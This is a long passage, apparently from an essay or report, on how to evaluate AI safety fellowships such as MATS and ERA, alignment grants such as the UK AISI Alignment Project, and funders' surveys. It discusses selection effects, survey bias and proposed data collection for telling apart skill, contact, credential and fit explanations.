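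The answers about connections should be compared with whom the fellows knew beforehand. In *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, MATS linked references to mentors' ratings for 86 fellows in cohort 9.0, 32 of whom applied with a referee from an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors in cohort 10.0 were more likely to pick applicants with such a referee. More than a third of the 86 fellows therefore arrived with at least one useful contact, who may have helped them find a job later.

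Alumni in an older MATS survey also cited skill more often than credentials. The 72 who replied in 2024 had attended between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. MATS reported that it had helped 49 per cent of them in job applications through the skill they gained, and 38 per cent through a credential that employers could recognise. Eighty-two per cent called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. The skill explanation may therefore need to include what fellows learn from each other.

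That report also has some evidence about context. Mentors who provided less value generally had little time or little mentoring experience, as the skill explanation predicts. But those alumni were describing the programme as it was at least three years ago, and "value" could include introductions to employers as well as teaching.

### Who answered, and where they work

The 2025 alumni survey was voluntary, and a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS had taken by the end of that year replied. People who are doing well and still feel attached to MATS are more likely to reply, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

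MATS also tabulated where the respondents work, but these columns look wrong. In all nine rows, the share at an AI safety organisation and the share at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) add up to more than 100 per cent. Some overlap would make sense, because a safety team at Google DeepMind could count as both. But across all the rows, 95 per cent of the 106 respondents are listed at a safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab, including all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1.

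In the text beside the table, MATS gives the share at safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more. Perhaps a script counted any answer to the question as a yes. An evaluator should leave both columns out until someone has checked the original answers.

MATS's other employment figures are more believable but don't help distinguish between the explanations. MATS announced that 80 per cent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Its current figure is 75 per cent of alumni from before 2026. The drop could be because the newer figure includes 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find work. All four explanations predict a high placement rate, and the rate would also be high if MATS simply picked people who would have succeeded anyway.

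### The coding test

Until cohort 9.0, MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal to help choose fellows. In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, MATS compared applicants' scores with whether they got in and how their mentors rated them.

| Cohort | Chance that someone who got in had outscored someone who didn't | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
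|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

If the test were useless, the figures in the second column would be about 50 per cent. The test therefore predicted who got in, but among the people admitted, better coders did not get better ratings. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

This matters for the credential explanation too. If MATS selects on something unrelated to research, employers who trust its judgement are mistaken and may eventually notice. But the inference that it does so is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in.

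An invented example shows the problem. A fellowship has 16 applicants and scores them from 0 to 3 on coding and from 0 to 3 on research judgement, with one applicant for every combination. A fellow's eventual rating will be the coding score plus twice the judgement score. The fellowship doesn't know this, and admits everyone whose two scores add up to at least 4:

| Coding score | Judgement scores of those admitted | Their ratings | Average rating |
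|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody admitted | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 6 and 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 5, 7 and 9 | 7 |

Among the six people admitted, coding scores have no correlation with the ratings, although in the whole pool each extra point for coding would add a point to the rating. Weak coders could get in only if their judgement was excellent, so those admitted did as well as the strong coders.

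If the fellowship now dropped the coding test and took the six applicants with the best judgement, drawing lots to break ties, the average rating would fall from 7 to about 6.8. Keeping the test but giving coding half as much weight as judgement would raise the average to about 7.2.

Something similar may well be happening at MATS, which combined several parts of the application into one score for cohort 10.0. In the whole pool, an applicant whom a mentor later chose had an 82 per cent chance of having scored higher than one whom no mentor chose. Among the roughly 600 who reached the last stage, the chance fell to 68 per cent, because those with very low scores had already gone.

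*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* makes the same point. MATS compared applicants' combined scores with their results on a five-hour engineering task, which Anthropic and OpenAI set for 87 of the applicants who reached the last stage. The correlation was only 0.05, but MATS warns that it would probably be higher in the whole applicant pool.

The coding results are still a fair reason for MATS to give the test less weight. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06, so among people good enough to get in for other reasons, a higher coding score was at best a slight advantage. To find out whether to drop the test altogether, MATS would have to admit a few people it would normally reject for their coding scores and see how they do.

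### What the ratings measure

To test the skill explanation, an evaluator needs a measure of research skill, and mentors' ratings are the obvious one. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS tried to predict these ratings from everything it knew about the fellows when they applied. The applications explained 8 per cent of the variance in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34 per cent in cohort 8.0 and 26 per cent in cohort 9.0, though MATS gives the limit as about 25 per cent in its summary.

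The summary may be closer to the truth than the table. Adding predictors to a model like this, even irrelevant ones, always increases the variance it explains. MATS appears to have used five predictors for cohort 7.0 and nine for the later two, with only 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort. Nine useless predictors would explain about 14 per cent of the variance among 67 people by chance. Adjusting for this lowers the three figures to about 0, 23 and 12 per cent.

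MATS suggests that two parts of the fellowship, the match with the mentor and the choice of project, account for much of the remaining variation in mentors' ratings. But some mentors also rate more generously than others. There are nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and an evaluator can't tell whether a high rating reflects a generous mentor or a good fellow.

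The ratings also don't isolate research skill. Mentors score fellows on knowledge of the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, MATS found that a single factor explained 60 to 69 per cent of the variance in the four scores. Mentors who think well of a fellow tend to score her highly on everything, so the ratings are quite a good measure of the mentor's trust, which is part of the contact explanation.

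Other measures of quality barely correlate with the mentors' ratings. Reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these scores and the mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The correlation with whether a fellow later published anything was never above 0.08. An evaluator's conclusion about who had done well could therefore depend on which measure they used.

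Mentors' ratings don't show whether fellows improved, because there are no comparable ratings from before the fellowship. A high score could mean that a fellow learned a lot or that she was already good.

Publications are easy to check, but they take time. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found that 62 per cent of fellows in cohort 6.0 had published something, against 14 per cent in cohort 9.0. The earlier cohort had had about two years to publish, and the later one about six months. An evaluator who ignored this difference might conclude that MATS had got much worse.

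Comparing fellows within cohorts is more interesting. MATS lists some fellows under numbers ending in .1, which appears to mean they stayed for the extension. In cohorts 5 to 8, 134 of the 179 fellows listed this way had published (75 per cent), compared with 69 of the 116 who apparently left after the main programme (59 per cent).

The skill explanation predicts a gap like this, because the people who stayed had more months of supervision. But they also had more paid months to finish a paper. And if MATS extends fellowships for people whose projects are going well, those people would have published more even without the extension.

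### People who leave

Alumni surveys are a poor source of evidence about fit, since people who have left the field have little reason to respond. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay instead looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS. Roughly 80 per cent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, though Clay judged this quickly and by eye, without a formal definition.

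The true figure may be lower. Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone back to banking may well leave it out. The profiles also don't show why the others left. They may have discovered that they disliked research, or loved it but failed to find a job. The fit explanation applies only in the first case.

The same goes for people who take a second fellowship. Of the 84 people from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 17 did another one, compared with 15 of the 218 from MATS. ERA's fellows may be earlier in their careers, they may have been unsure and wanted to try the work again, or MATS's mentors may have had more jobs to offer. One commenter on Clay's post thought that some people need six months to change careers instead of three.

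Clay also estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Like the ARISE trainees who took jobs in Europe, they may be using their new skills where the funder did not intend. An evaluator should record these moves separately from moves into unrelated work such as banking, because people at frontier labs may be helping to build more powerful AI.

In 2023, ERA published a theory of change for its fellowship, which then lasted eight weeks and covered extreme risks in general. ERA listed its assumptions and stated its confidence in each. It had high confidence that networking leads to collaboration, but low confidence that fellows would stay in the field, since some came to find out whether it suited them. The previous year's fellows had rated finding this out as one of the most valuable parts of the programme.

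ERA then raised the awkward question of how a fellowship can tell whether it is succeeding or just rationalising whatever happens, if staying and leaving both count as success. One answer is to decide beforehand which departures will count. A departure might count if the fellow was unsure at the start, can say what she learned about the work that put her off, and has something else she wants to do. It would not count if she wanted to stay but could not find a job, or if the programme itself put her off. ERA did list that last case as a failure.

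Some cases will still be hard to classify. One person told MATS in 2024 that the fellowship had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, then added, "maybe a realization for the better?"

A reader who works as an impact consultant praised ERA's theory of change and asked ERA to think about mechanisms, meaning what it was about the timing, the length or the way ERA matched mentors with fellows that made good results more likely. The request was useful, but it covers only the resource, and a configuration also needs to state the fellow's response. For example, eight weeks may be long enough for a fellow to get badly stuck and find out whether she enjoys working her way out.

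ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now presents stories of former fellows who are working on the risks from AI, including one who calls the fellowship a turning point in her career. An evaluator could draft configurations from stories like these. To test the fit explanation, ERA would also need to collect stories from the people who left.

### Figures from other fellowships

Other fellowships mostly publish placement rates, which are consistent with all four explanations. In an audit of 17 programmes, Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs cited a rate of 90 per cent in its recruitment posts and Talos cited 58 of 83 alumni in an appeal to donors. Only 2 of the 17 published the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

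In Anthropic's fellowship, the mentors work for the company most likely to hire the fellows. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65 per cent have published work from the four-month programme, and over 35 per cent of past fellows joined the company full time. The contact explanation predicts such hiring, since the people who decide can ask a colleague who has worked with the fellow for months. But Anthropic presumably also selects fellows it might want to hire, and its supervision may have made them better researchers. It would help to know how often other safety organisations make offers to fellows who apply.

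The first cohort, which had 10 to 15 places, did better, with more than 80 per cent of its fellows producing a paper, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Mentors may have had less time for each fellow as the programme grew, which would fit the skill explanation. Or the latest fellows may not have had time to publish yet, as with MATS's cohort 9.0.

ARENA, a five-week course in London on machine learning for AI safety, judges itself partly by whether it improves participants' skills, brings them into the AI safety community and speeds up their change of career. These goals come close to the skill and contact explanations, and an evaluator could test each of them. But ARENA's reports give prominence to enjoyment, which they say was rated 9.7 out of 10 by the 29 people on the course in January and February 2026 and 8.8 by the 26 on the next one. These ratings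 don't show which explanation is right, because people can enjoy a course for what they learned, for the friends they made or for unrelated reasons such as the food.

TARA, where participants work through ARENA's curriculum together on Saturdays, asked a better question. Its report, *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, says that participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent on average. That is still a guess, but it concerns a specific curriculum, and someone could check it by counting how many people who start the curriculum alone finish it.

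Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* drew on participants' own accounts and also traced the careers of 101 people before and after the camp, which puts small teams to work on a project for a few weeks. It estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. That figure is far less flattering than those most fellowships publish, though the camp is short and takes people who are new to the field. The assessment also warned that some participants who became more involved might have done so without the camp.

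### Data that would separate the four

A fellowship that wanted to tell the explanations apart could collect most of what it needs with a few short forms:

| What to record | When | Result that would support one explanation over the others |
|---|---|---|
| A short research task, marked by outsiders who don't know who was a fellow | Before and after the fellowship | Skill: fellows improve more than similar applicants, especially if their mentor had time for them |
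| Hours that each mentor spends with each fellow | Every week | Skill: more hours go with more improvement |
| People the fellow knows at organisations that might hire them | At admission and at the end | Contact: offers come through people the fellow met during the programme |
| Every job application, interview and offer, with dates | From admission until 18 months after the end | Credential: strangers start inviting fellows to interview before they have done any research there |
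| The fellow's own estimate of the chance of being in research in two years | At admission, halfway and at the end | Fit: estimates move a long way in both directions, and people act on them |
| The employer's reason for the interview and for the offer | When the fellow gets a job | Credential or contact, depending on whether the employer relied on the fellowship's name or on someone's word |

The fellowship also needs a comparison group for the research task and the job records, such as the applicants who narrowly missed a place. It could pay them for their time on the task. It should ask for permission to use the data on the application form, as Thomas-Walters suggests.

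Dates also matter because the main goal of MATS, according to Kidd, is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and not always to produce careers that would never have happened. If so, a narrowly rejected applicant who finds the same job a year later than a fellow is evidence that MATS works. A survey that records only current jobs would miss this. Every cohort also needs follow-up at the same intervals, say 6 and 18 months.

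To find out whether fellows are only taking jobs from other candidates, Thomas-Walters proposes asking hiring managers what they would have done if the fellow had not applied and who the other finalists were. Even if there was an equally good runner-up, the fellowship may have saved the employer a long search, which is a benefit under the credential explanation.

An evaluator could also test the credential explanation without waiting for careers to develop. Twenty hiring managers might each grade 30 anonymous CVs, with the fellowship's name left on a random half of them. This would produce 600 grades, and nobody would lose a place on the fellowship, because the evaluator would be randomising CVs and not people. The sample would still be only 20 managers, who may differ a lot, and they may grade CVs more carefully in an exercise than when they are busy at work. But if the name made no difference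 to the grades, the credential explanation would be doubtful.

Since one cohort is too small to test most claims about context, several fellowships should use the same forms. Job histories and publications are mostly public, so a fellowship can collect them later. But it has to ask fellows what they expect and whom they already know before they arrive, on the form they fill in when they accept their place. Someone who has spent a year working with a mentor's friends may not remember which of them she had already met.

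## Evaluating alignment grants

A fellowship comes with a mentor and colleagues, but a grant may provide only money, so it is harder to say what its recipient is responding to. The same $25,000 might let one researcher finish a paper and lead another to resign from a software company.

### Six things a grant can do

Each row of this table is a configuration:

| What the grant does | Context | Response | Outcome | What would count against it |
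|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys time | A researcher has the skills and a plan, but other work fills the week | The researcher drops the other work and concentrates on the plan | The project gets finished | Grantees do as much other work as before |
| Makes it safe to leave a job | Someone wants to switch to alignment but fears for their income or career | They stop worrying about a gap in pay and resign | They work on alignment full time | A promise of money if the move fails persuades nobody to resign |
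| Pays for computing | The experiment costs more than the team can afford | The team plans an experiment it had ruled out | Results at a larger scale | The team runs the experiments it had already planned, or leaves credits unspent |
| Signals quality | Other funders have many applicants and little time | They take the first grant as a sign that someone has checked | They fund the grantee too | Funders who can't see the first grant rate the applicant just as highly |
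| Steers people towards a topic | A researcher has useful skills and is free to choose a new subject | They see how their skills apply to alignment | They stay with the topic after the grant ends | They return to their old subject, or had planned the work anyway |
| Replaces other money | Another funder would have paid | The other funder spends its money elsewhere | The project is unchanged, and some other project gains | Similar applicants who are turned down find no other money and give up |

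The same salary can buy someone time and make it safe for them to leave, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, while he was a PhD student in 2022. He describes its effect in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving. He had worried about money and career stability, and after the grant "there was no excuse anymore". He was also encouraged that someone else was willing to bet money on him. He says little about having more time, so his account fits the safety effect better, though the grant also gave him some confidence.

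A commenter on the post suggested insurance for people who leave a job to start a project that brings others into the field. If the project failed and they couldn't find another decent job, the funder would pay them a stipend for up to five years. The commenter expected few claims. The scheme would also be a good test of why people stay in their jobs. If fear keeps them there, the guarantee should persuade many to resign, even though most would never receive any money. Hardly anyone should resign if the obstacle is that they need a salary while they do the work.

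The context that signalling needs probably exists here. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, says a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year. Anyone deciding at that speed has reason to rely on other people's judgement. Similarly, the manager of a small new fund for research on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) that he often learns more from who an applicant is than from the application. He worries that known people therefore get more than they should and that the field becomes insular, which would be an unwanted outcome of the same mechanism.

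Replacement has become more likely because many funders now make AI safety grants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), which announces the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, says that few others made such grants when the fund began in 2017. The fund's managers have sent Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders consider the same projects, almost all the applications they had permission to share. When more than one funder wants to fund a project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

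Suppose one funder is giving away $1 million, another is giving away $4 million, and both want to fund a $100,000 project. The smaller funder pays $20,000 and the larger pays $80,000. If the smaller funder had stayed out, the larger would have paid the full $100,000 and the project would still have gone ahead. The smaller funder's $20,000 therefore made possible $20,000 worth of whatever the larger one funded next, and an evaluator would be wrong to credit it with a fifth of the shared project.

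### What 329 careers can show

The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Recipients included MATS, university groups, conferences and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Bergal, who works on the team, bases much of her case for this spending on surveys the team ran in 2020 and 2023.

In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One section asked them to list the four biggest influences on their career path in their own words, so they could include personal influences such as a partner. Sixty per cent listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were listed most often, by 82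 people, followed by 80,000 Hours (66), the effective altruism movement's conferences (38) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety (37).

These answers are useful evidence about how people enter the field. Someone who mentions a student group without being prompted almost certainly belonged to one, and an evaluator studying these pathways should look at student groups early on. A career usually has several causes, which the four slots allow for, so no single programme should get all the credit. Only six people named MATS, but the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting.

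The 60 per cent is probably too high because, as Bergal points out, the team found some respondents through organisations that do capacity building themselves, and respondents knew who was asking. If 100 of the 329 had come through such organisations and 90 of those had named one, the share among everyone else would be about 47 per cent. The figure also depends on how much of the field the team funds. If the team took over the funding of every student group, the percentage would rise even though nobody's career had changed.

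The main problem is that nearly everyone in the survey was already in the field or close to it, which better sampling of the field would not fix. The 2020 survey had the same problem. The team invited people whom it and its advisers expected to do valuable work, so people whom a programme had failed to influence had little chance of an invitation. Non-response was not the problem, since 217 of the 242 people invited replied.

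In an invented example, everyone in the field answers a survey, and 60 people name each of two programmes:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field who name it | 60 | 60 |
| People it reached | 200 | 6,000 |
| Share of those people now in the field | 30% | 1% |
| Share of similar people it didn't reach who are now in the field | 1% | 1% |

Programme A changed many careers and Programme B changed none, yet they look identical in the survey. The 60 people who credit Programme B are sincere, since they went through it and can't know that they would have entered the field anyway. The survey would also miss anyone who left Programme B and abandoned the subject. It estimates P(programme | in the field), while the funder needs P(in the field | programme) − P(in the field | no programme).

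Other organisations have already claimed more than the result supports. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites it straight after writing that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without such programmes. The survey can't show this, though it may be true. 80,000 Hours is also one of the team's grantees and the second most common answer in the survey.

Coefficient Giving could do better by starting from the programmes. It could ask grantees for their attendance lists from 2022 and the names of people they turned away, then look up what everyone is doing now. Arb Research traced 101 people from AI Safety Camp in much this way. Coefficient Giving would still have to ask whether each programme would have run without its money, because 80,000 Hours, for example, might have had the same influence without a grant.

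Evaluators could also ask how much sooner people entered the field. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that one of its career grants and a fellowship got him started much faster, but that he would probably have entered the field anyway. His colleague Catherine Brewer thought that friends at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had led her to start perhaps six months earlier.

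The size of the benefit depends heavily on whether the person would have joined the field anyway. Bergal's basic argument is that persuading an equally talented friend to join you for life nearly doubles your impact. A friend who joins for a 40-year career adds 40 years of work, but one who would have joined anyway and arrives six months earlier adds only half a year, or one eightieth as much. Those six months might be worth more than one eightieth of a career if the next few years are unusually important, as many people in the field believe.

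### Events that make a career change feel possible

Bergal offers one explanation of why programmes and events work, and she labels it as speculation. People may follow a subject online in a detached way, and then meet others in person who are at a similar point in their careers. After that, they take the idea of changing career more seriously. As a configuration, this could read:

> When someone follows AI safety online but knows nobody who has moved into the field, a few days with people at the same stage makes the move seem like something they could do too, so they start applying for places and jobs.

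Organisers could ask everyone they accept, before the event and a month after, how likely they are to apply for something in the field within six months, and then count the applications. If the estimates changed as much for people who already had friends in the field as for people who knew nobody, the theory would be wrong about the context. If the estimates hardly changed but people applied anyway, the theory would be wrong about the response.

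The stories in the post suggest two rival explanations. Max Nadeau went to a small retreat in 2022, where another guest offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning boot camp. He had expected to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed for six weeks, and an internship followed. Contact with an employer seems to explain his story better than a change in what he thought possible. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, was struck by how much the organisers of another 2022 workshop had spent on each guest. He took it as a "costly signal" that the subject was worth his time in particular.

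| Explanation | Cheapest event that should still work | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting peers makes the move seem possible | A weekend in a hostel with no employers present | People apply to many places, including ones that sent nobody |
| Employers meet people they want to hire | An afternoon with plenty of recruiters | Applications and offers cluster at the organisations that sent someone |
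| The expense shows guests that they are wanted | None, because the cost is the point | A plain venue with the same guests has less effect |

An organisation that runs several retreats a year could change one of these things at a time. It would also need to follow people on the waiting list for comparison, since anyone willing to spend a weekend on AI safety may already be close to a decision.

Bergal says she cherry-picked the nine people whose stories she tells, choosing them because she thinks they do important work. Two of the nine now work at Coefficient Giving. The stories are a good source of draft configurations, but evaluators can't use them to test any.

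### Doubts about bringing in more people

Bergal thinks that many recent hires at large safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building organisations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that he didn't know how many of them were capable of it. He found it very unclear whether MATS or Redwood had the better approach to getting more safety research done. Bergal says capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to the public, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger than the harms.

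In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter guessed that about half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. This is a claim about context, because a grant that funds a newcomer's time is worth little if the work has no value by the time it is finished. Someone replied that most of what people in the field achieve doesn't come from their research, and that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute. The first commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, but expected that an AI agent could soon do the job of anyone without some background in AI safety. In a separate exchange, a reader asked whether the time left before advanced AI arrives should count in favour of direct work. The reply was that many people go from getting involved to doing useful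 work in under a year.

Another worry was that people trained with safety money will go on to make AI more capable. In a hypothetical example from one reply, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, but 500 more people are also speeding up AI, and the ratio alone doesn't show whether the result is better overall. A commenter from MATS said that eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities.

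One commenter went further and argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were products of early capacity building, in which case the whole effort may have done more harm than good. Bergal answered that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would be facing the same risks more blindly. Oliver Habryka, who started Lightcone Commons, made a similar point but thought it quite plausible that the overall effect was negative, a question that evaluating a grant cannot settle.

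Habryka's other suggestion is easier to use. He thinks some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening. A funder could record each grantee's employer two years later and sort the employers by this test. It should also record what grantees gave up, since another commenter had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills.

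### The Alignment Project

Grants for research projects work through different mechanisms from grants for careers. One example is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The total available is £27 million, and first-round grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

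UK AISI says the money will "remove barriers" by supporting people, time, computing and collaboration. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* offers cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers. UK AISI also plans to steer the research, and its *Our priority research areas* arranges questions by discipline so that an economist or a mathematician can go straight to the ones that suit them.

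The Alignment Project does not seem designed to make it safe to leave a job. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. Grants do not cover training, and career changers with no record of relevant work are less likely to succeed. Independent researchers can apply, but UK AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that manages the money.

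The three awards that UK AISI describes in detail probably depend on different mechanisms:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Steering is the obvious explanation, and an evaluator can check their publications before the grant and after it.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test, at a meaningful scale, a way of training models that should make the outcome easier to predict. Computing may matter most here. The evaluator would ask what they could have run without the credits.
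- LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system meant to be safe by design. It hardly needed steering towards safety, so the main question is whether somebody else would have paid.

Averaging over all 60 would hide these differences.

UK AISI will learn a good deal about whether the projects deliver. It pays monthly in arrears once grantees have reported on their milestones, and a research sponsor typically has a monthly call with them. At the end, it checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. These reports could show that a team used its credits or hired a researcher on time. They are weaker evidence about responses, because a grantee who wants to be paid has little reason to write that the money made no difference. (University C's staff kept quiet about their paper-based grants office for much the same reason.)

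The reports also can't show what would have happened without the grant. Applicants must declare any other funding they have, but not what they would do if UK AISI turned them down. For an older scheme, the Challenge Fund, described in *Grants*, UK AISI asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". None of the Alignment Project's five selection criteria covers this.

At the start, the grants were perhaps less likely to replace money from other funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. But an economist or physicist could also have applied to the usual funders in their own field.

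The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded are the best available comparison group. In two years, an evaluator could check whether they did their projects anyway, who paid, and whether they still work on alignment. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50 per cent, comparing the 60 funded applicants with these 41 gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so only a difference of about 20 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The panel presumably chose the stronger proposals, which would make the grants look more effective than they are.

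All 101 applicants had the chance to spend several weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from UK AISI. If those conversations persuaded a physicist that alignment was interesting, she may keep working on it without a grant. The comparison would then show the effect of the money and computing but miss much of how the programme steered researchers toward alignment.

UK AISI has unintentionally created another test of its grants' effects. In February 2026 it announced that a second round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Some newcomers will therefore finish their projects with no obvious next grant. If they continue working on alignment anyway, the project changed what they want to study. Otherwise, UK AISI only paid for some papers, which may still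 have been worth the money.

### Looking back at old grants

No alignment funder seems to have published an evaluation in 2025 or 2026 that follows all its grants to their results. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave detailed reasons for closing it but did not report what its nine years of grants had achieved.

*Review of past grants*, an outsider's small attempt at evaluation, criticizes the fund and its sister funds for publishing what they pay out but not the results. The reviewer looked up a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off, and found no mention of the game online almost two years later. This suggests that the grant failed, but doesn't explain why. A single apparent failure is also as selective as a success story, because readers can't tell from it how many other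 grants did well.

The fund has published a list that suggests a better evaluation. *The grant decision boundary* describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, such as requests for stipends for six months of independent research, with the details fictionalised. The managers presumably still have the real list. Comparing the accepted and rejected applicants today would show what the fund's decisions changed, and finding out which rejected applicants got money elsewhere would measure replacement directly.

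The corrigibility fund is in an even better position, because its manager has recorded his judgements before the results are in. He read over 100 applications and rated each as not promising, promising or very promising. He then had Anthropic's AI model Claude rate 93 of them separately. In 21 per cent of cases, only one of the two rated the application promising or very promising. If he looks up all the applicants in a year or two, including those he rejected, he will find out whether his ratings predicted anything. Twenty or so disagreements are too few to show whether he or Claude is the better judge, but the check would take him only a few hours.

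His stated aims also suggest a configuration to test. He thinks that spending $25,000 to move someone from capabilities work to alignment matters far more than the project the money pays for. He admits that most people don't change path easily and that those who do are prone to drift away. He thinks the most promising applicants seem to be "itching to get into the space", but these people are also the most likely to get in without his help. He partly guards against this by being reluctant to fund research that a company such as Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do.

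### A one-page record

A grantmaker could make most of these checks possible by filling in one page before telling the applicant the decision. Here is an invented example, for a grant of $25,000, the median request to the corrigibility fund:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Grant | Six months' pay for a software engineer to do research on corrigibility |
| Expected response | She stops worrying about losing her income, so she resigns |
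| Context relied on | She already has a research plan, can't afford six months without pay, and has no other offer of funding |
| Early sign | She hands in her notice within six weeks of hearing about the grant (70% likely) |
| What would count against this | She had already resigned, or she keeps her job and works on the project at weekends |
| Dates for checking | Six weeks after the decision, then 12 months after the money runs out |
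| Person responsible | Someone named, with a deputy |

The early sign should be an event with a date, because evidence of "making good progress" is too easy to find. It should also show how the recipient responded to the grant, since spending the money on schedule would show only that they received it. For a computing grant, the sign might be that the team starts an experiment it had listed as unaffordable. For a steering grant, it might be that the researcher turns down a project in their old field.

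The percentage lets a grantmaker learn from many pages at once. If the grantmaker gave each of 40 early signs a 70 per cent chance, about 28 should appear. If only 15 do, the grantmaker is too optimistic about how people respond, even if every grantee reports positively. Sorting the pages by context may then show where the grantmaker was too optimistic, though 40 grants are enough to detect only large differences.

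At one page per grant and 15 minutes a page, 40 grants would take ten hours. The manager of the corrigibility fund spent about 13 hours reviewing applications a second time with Claude. It would be worth filling in another ten pages for applicants who narrowly missed out, predicting what they will do without the money. Only those pages can show replacement, and the application form would need to ask for permission to contact applicants later.

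The last row of the table matters because a prediction due for checking in 2028 is of little use if it is in the inbox of someone who left in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are moving on to other work, and one of them writes that the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people.

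## Evaluating an alignment research agenda

A funder that backs a research agenda is betting on a line of work as well as the people who do it. In mechanistic interpretability, the bet is that understanding how neural networks work internally will help researchers notice when an AI system is misaligned. Fellows and grantees respond to money and supervision, but neural networks don't, so it isn't obvious that realist evaluation can help evaluate the agenda.

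### Social claims and technical claims

People who promote an agenda usually make social claims about researchers and technical claims about AI models. The social claim is that the agenda gives newcomers manageable problems, shared tools and quick feedback, so more people take it up and build on each other's results. The technical claim is that a method will reveal or change something in a model under certain conditions.

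Social claims suit realist evaluation, since the tools are a resource and a newcomer's decision to use them is a response. Technical claims are harder to place. "This method works on models of this kind" has a context and an outcome, and also a mechanism if someone can explain how the method produces the result. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo start from a definition of mechanisms as "unobservable physical, social, or psychological processes", which allows for physical mechanisms. Generative causation applies to a tennis ball under water, so it should also apply to a neural network.

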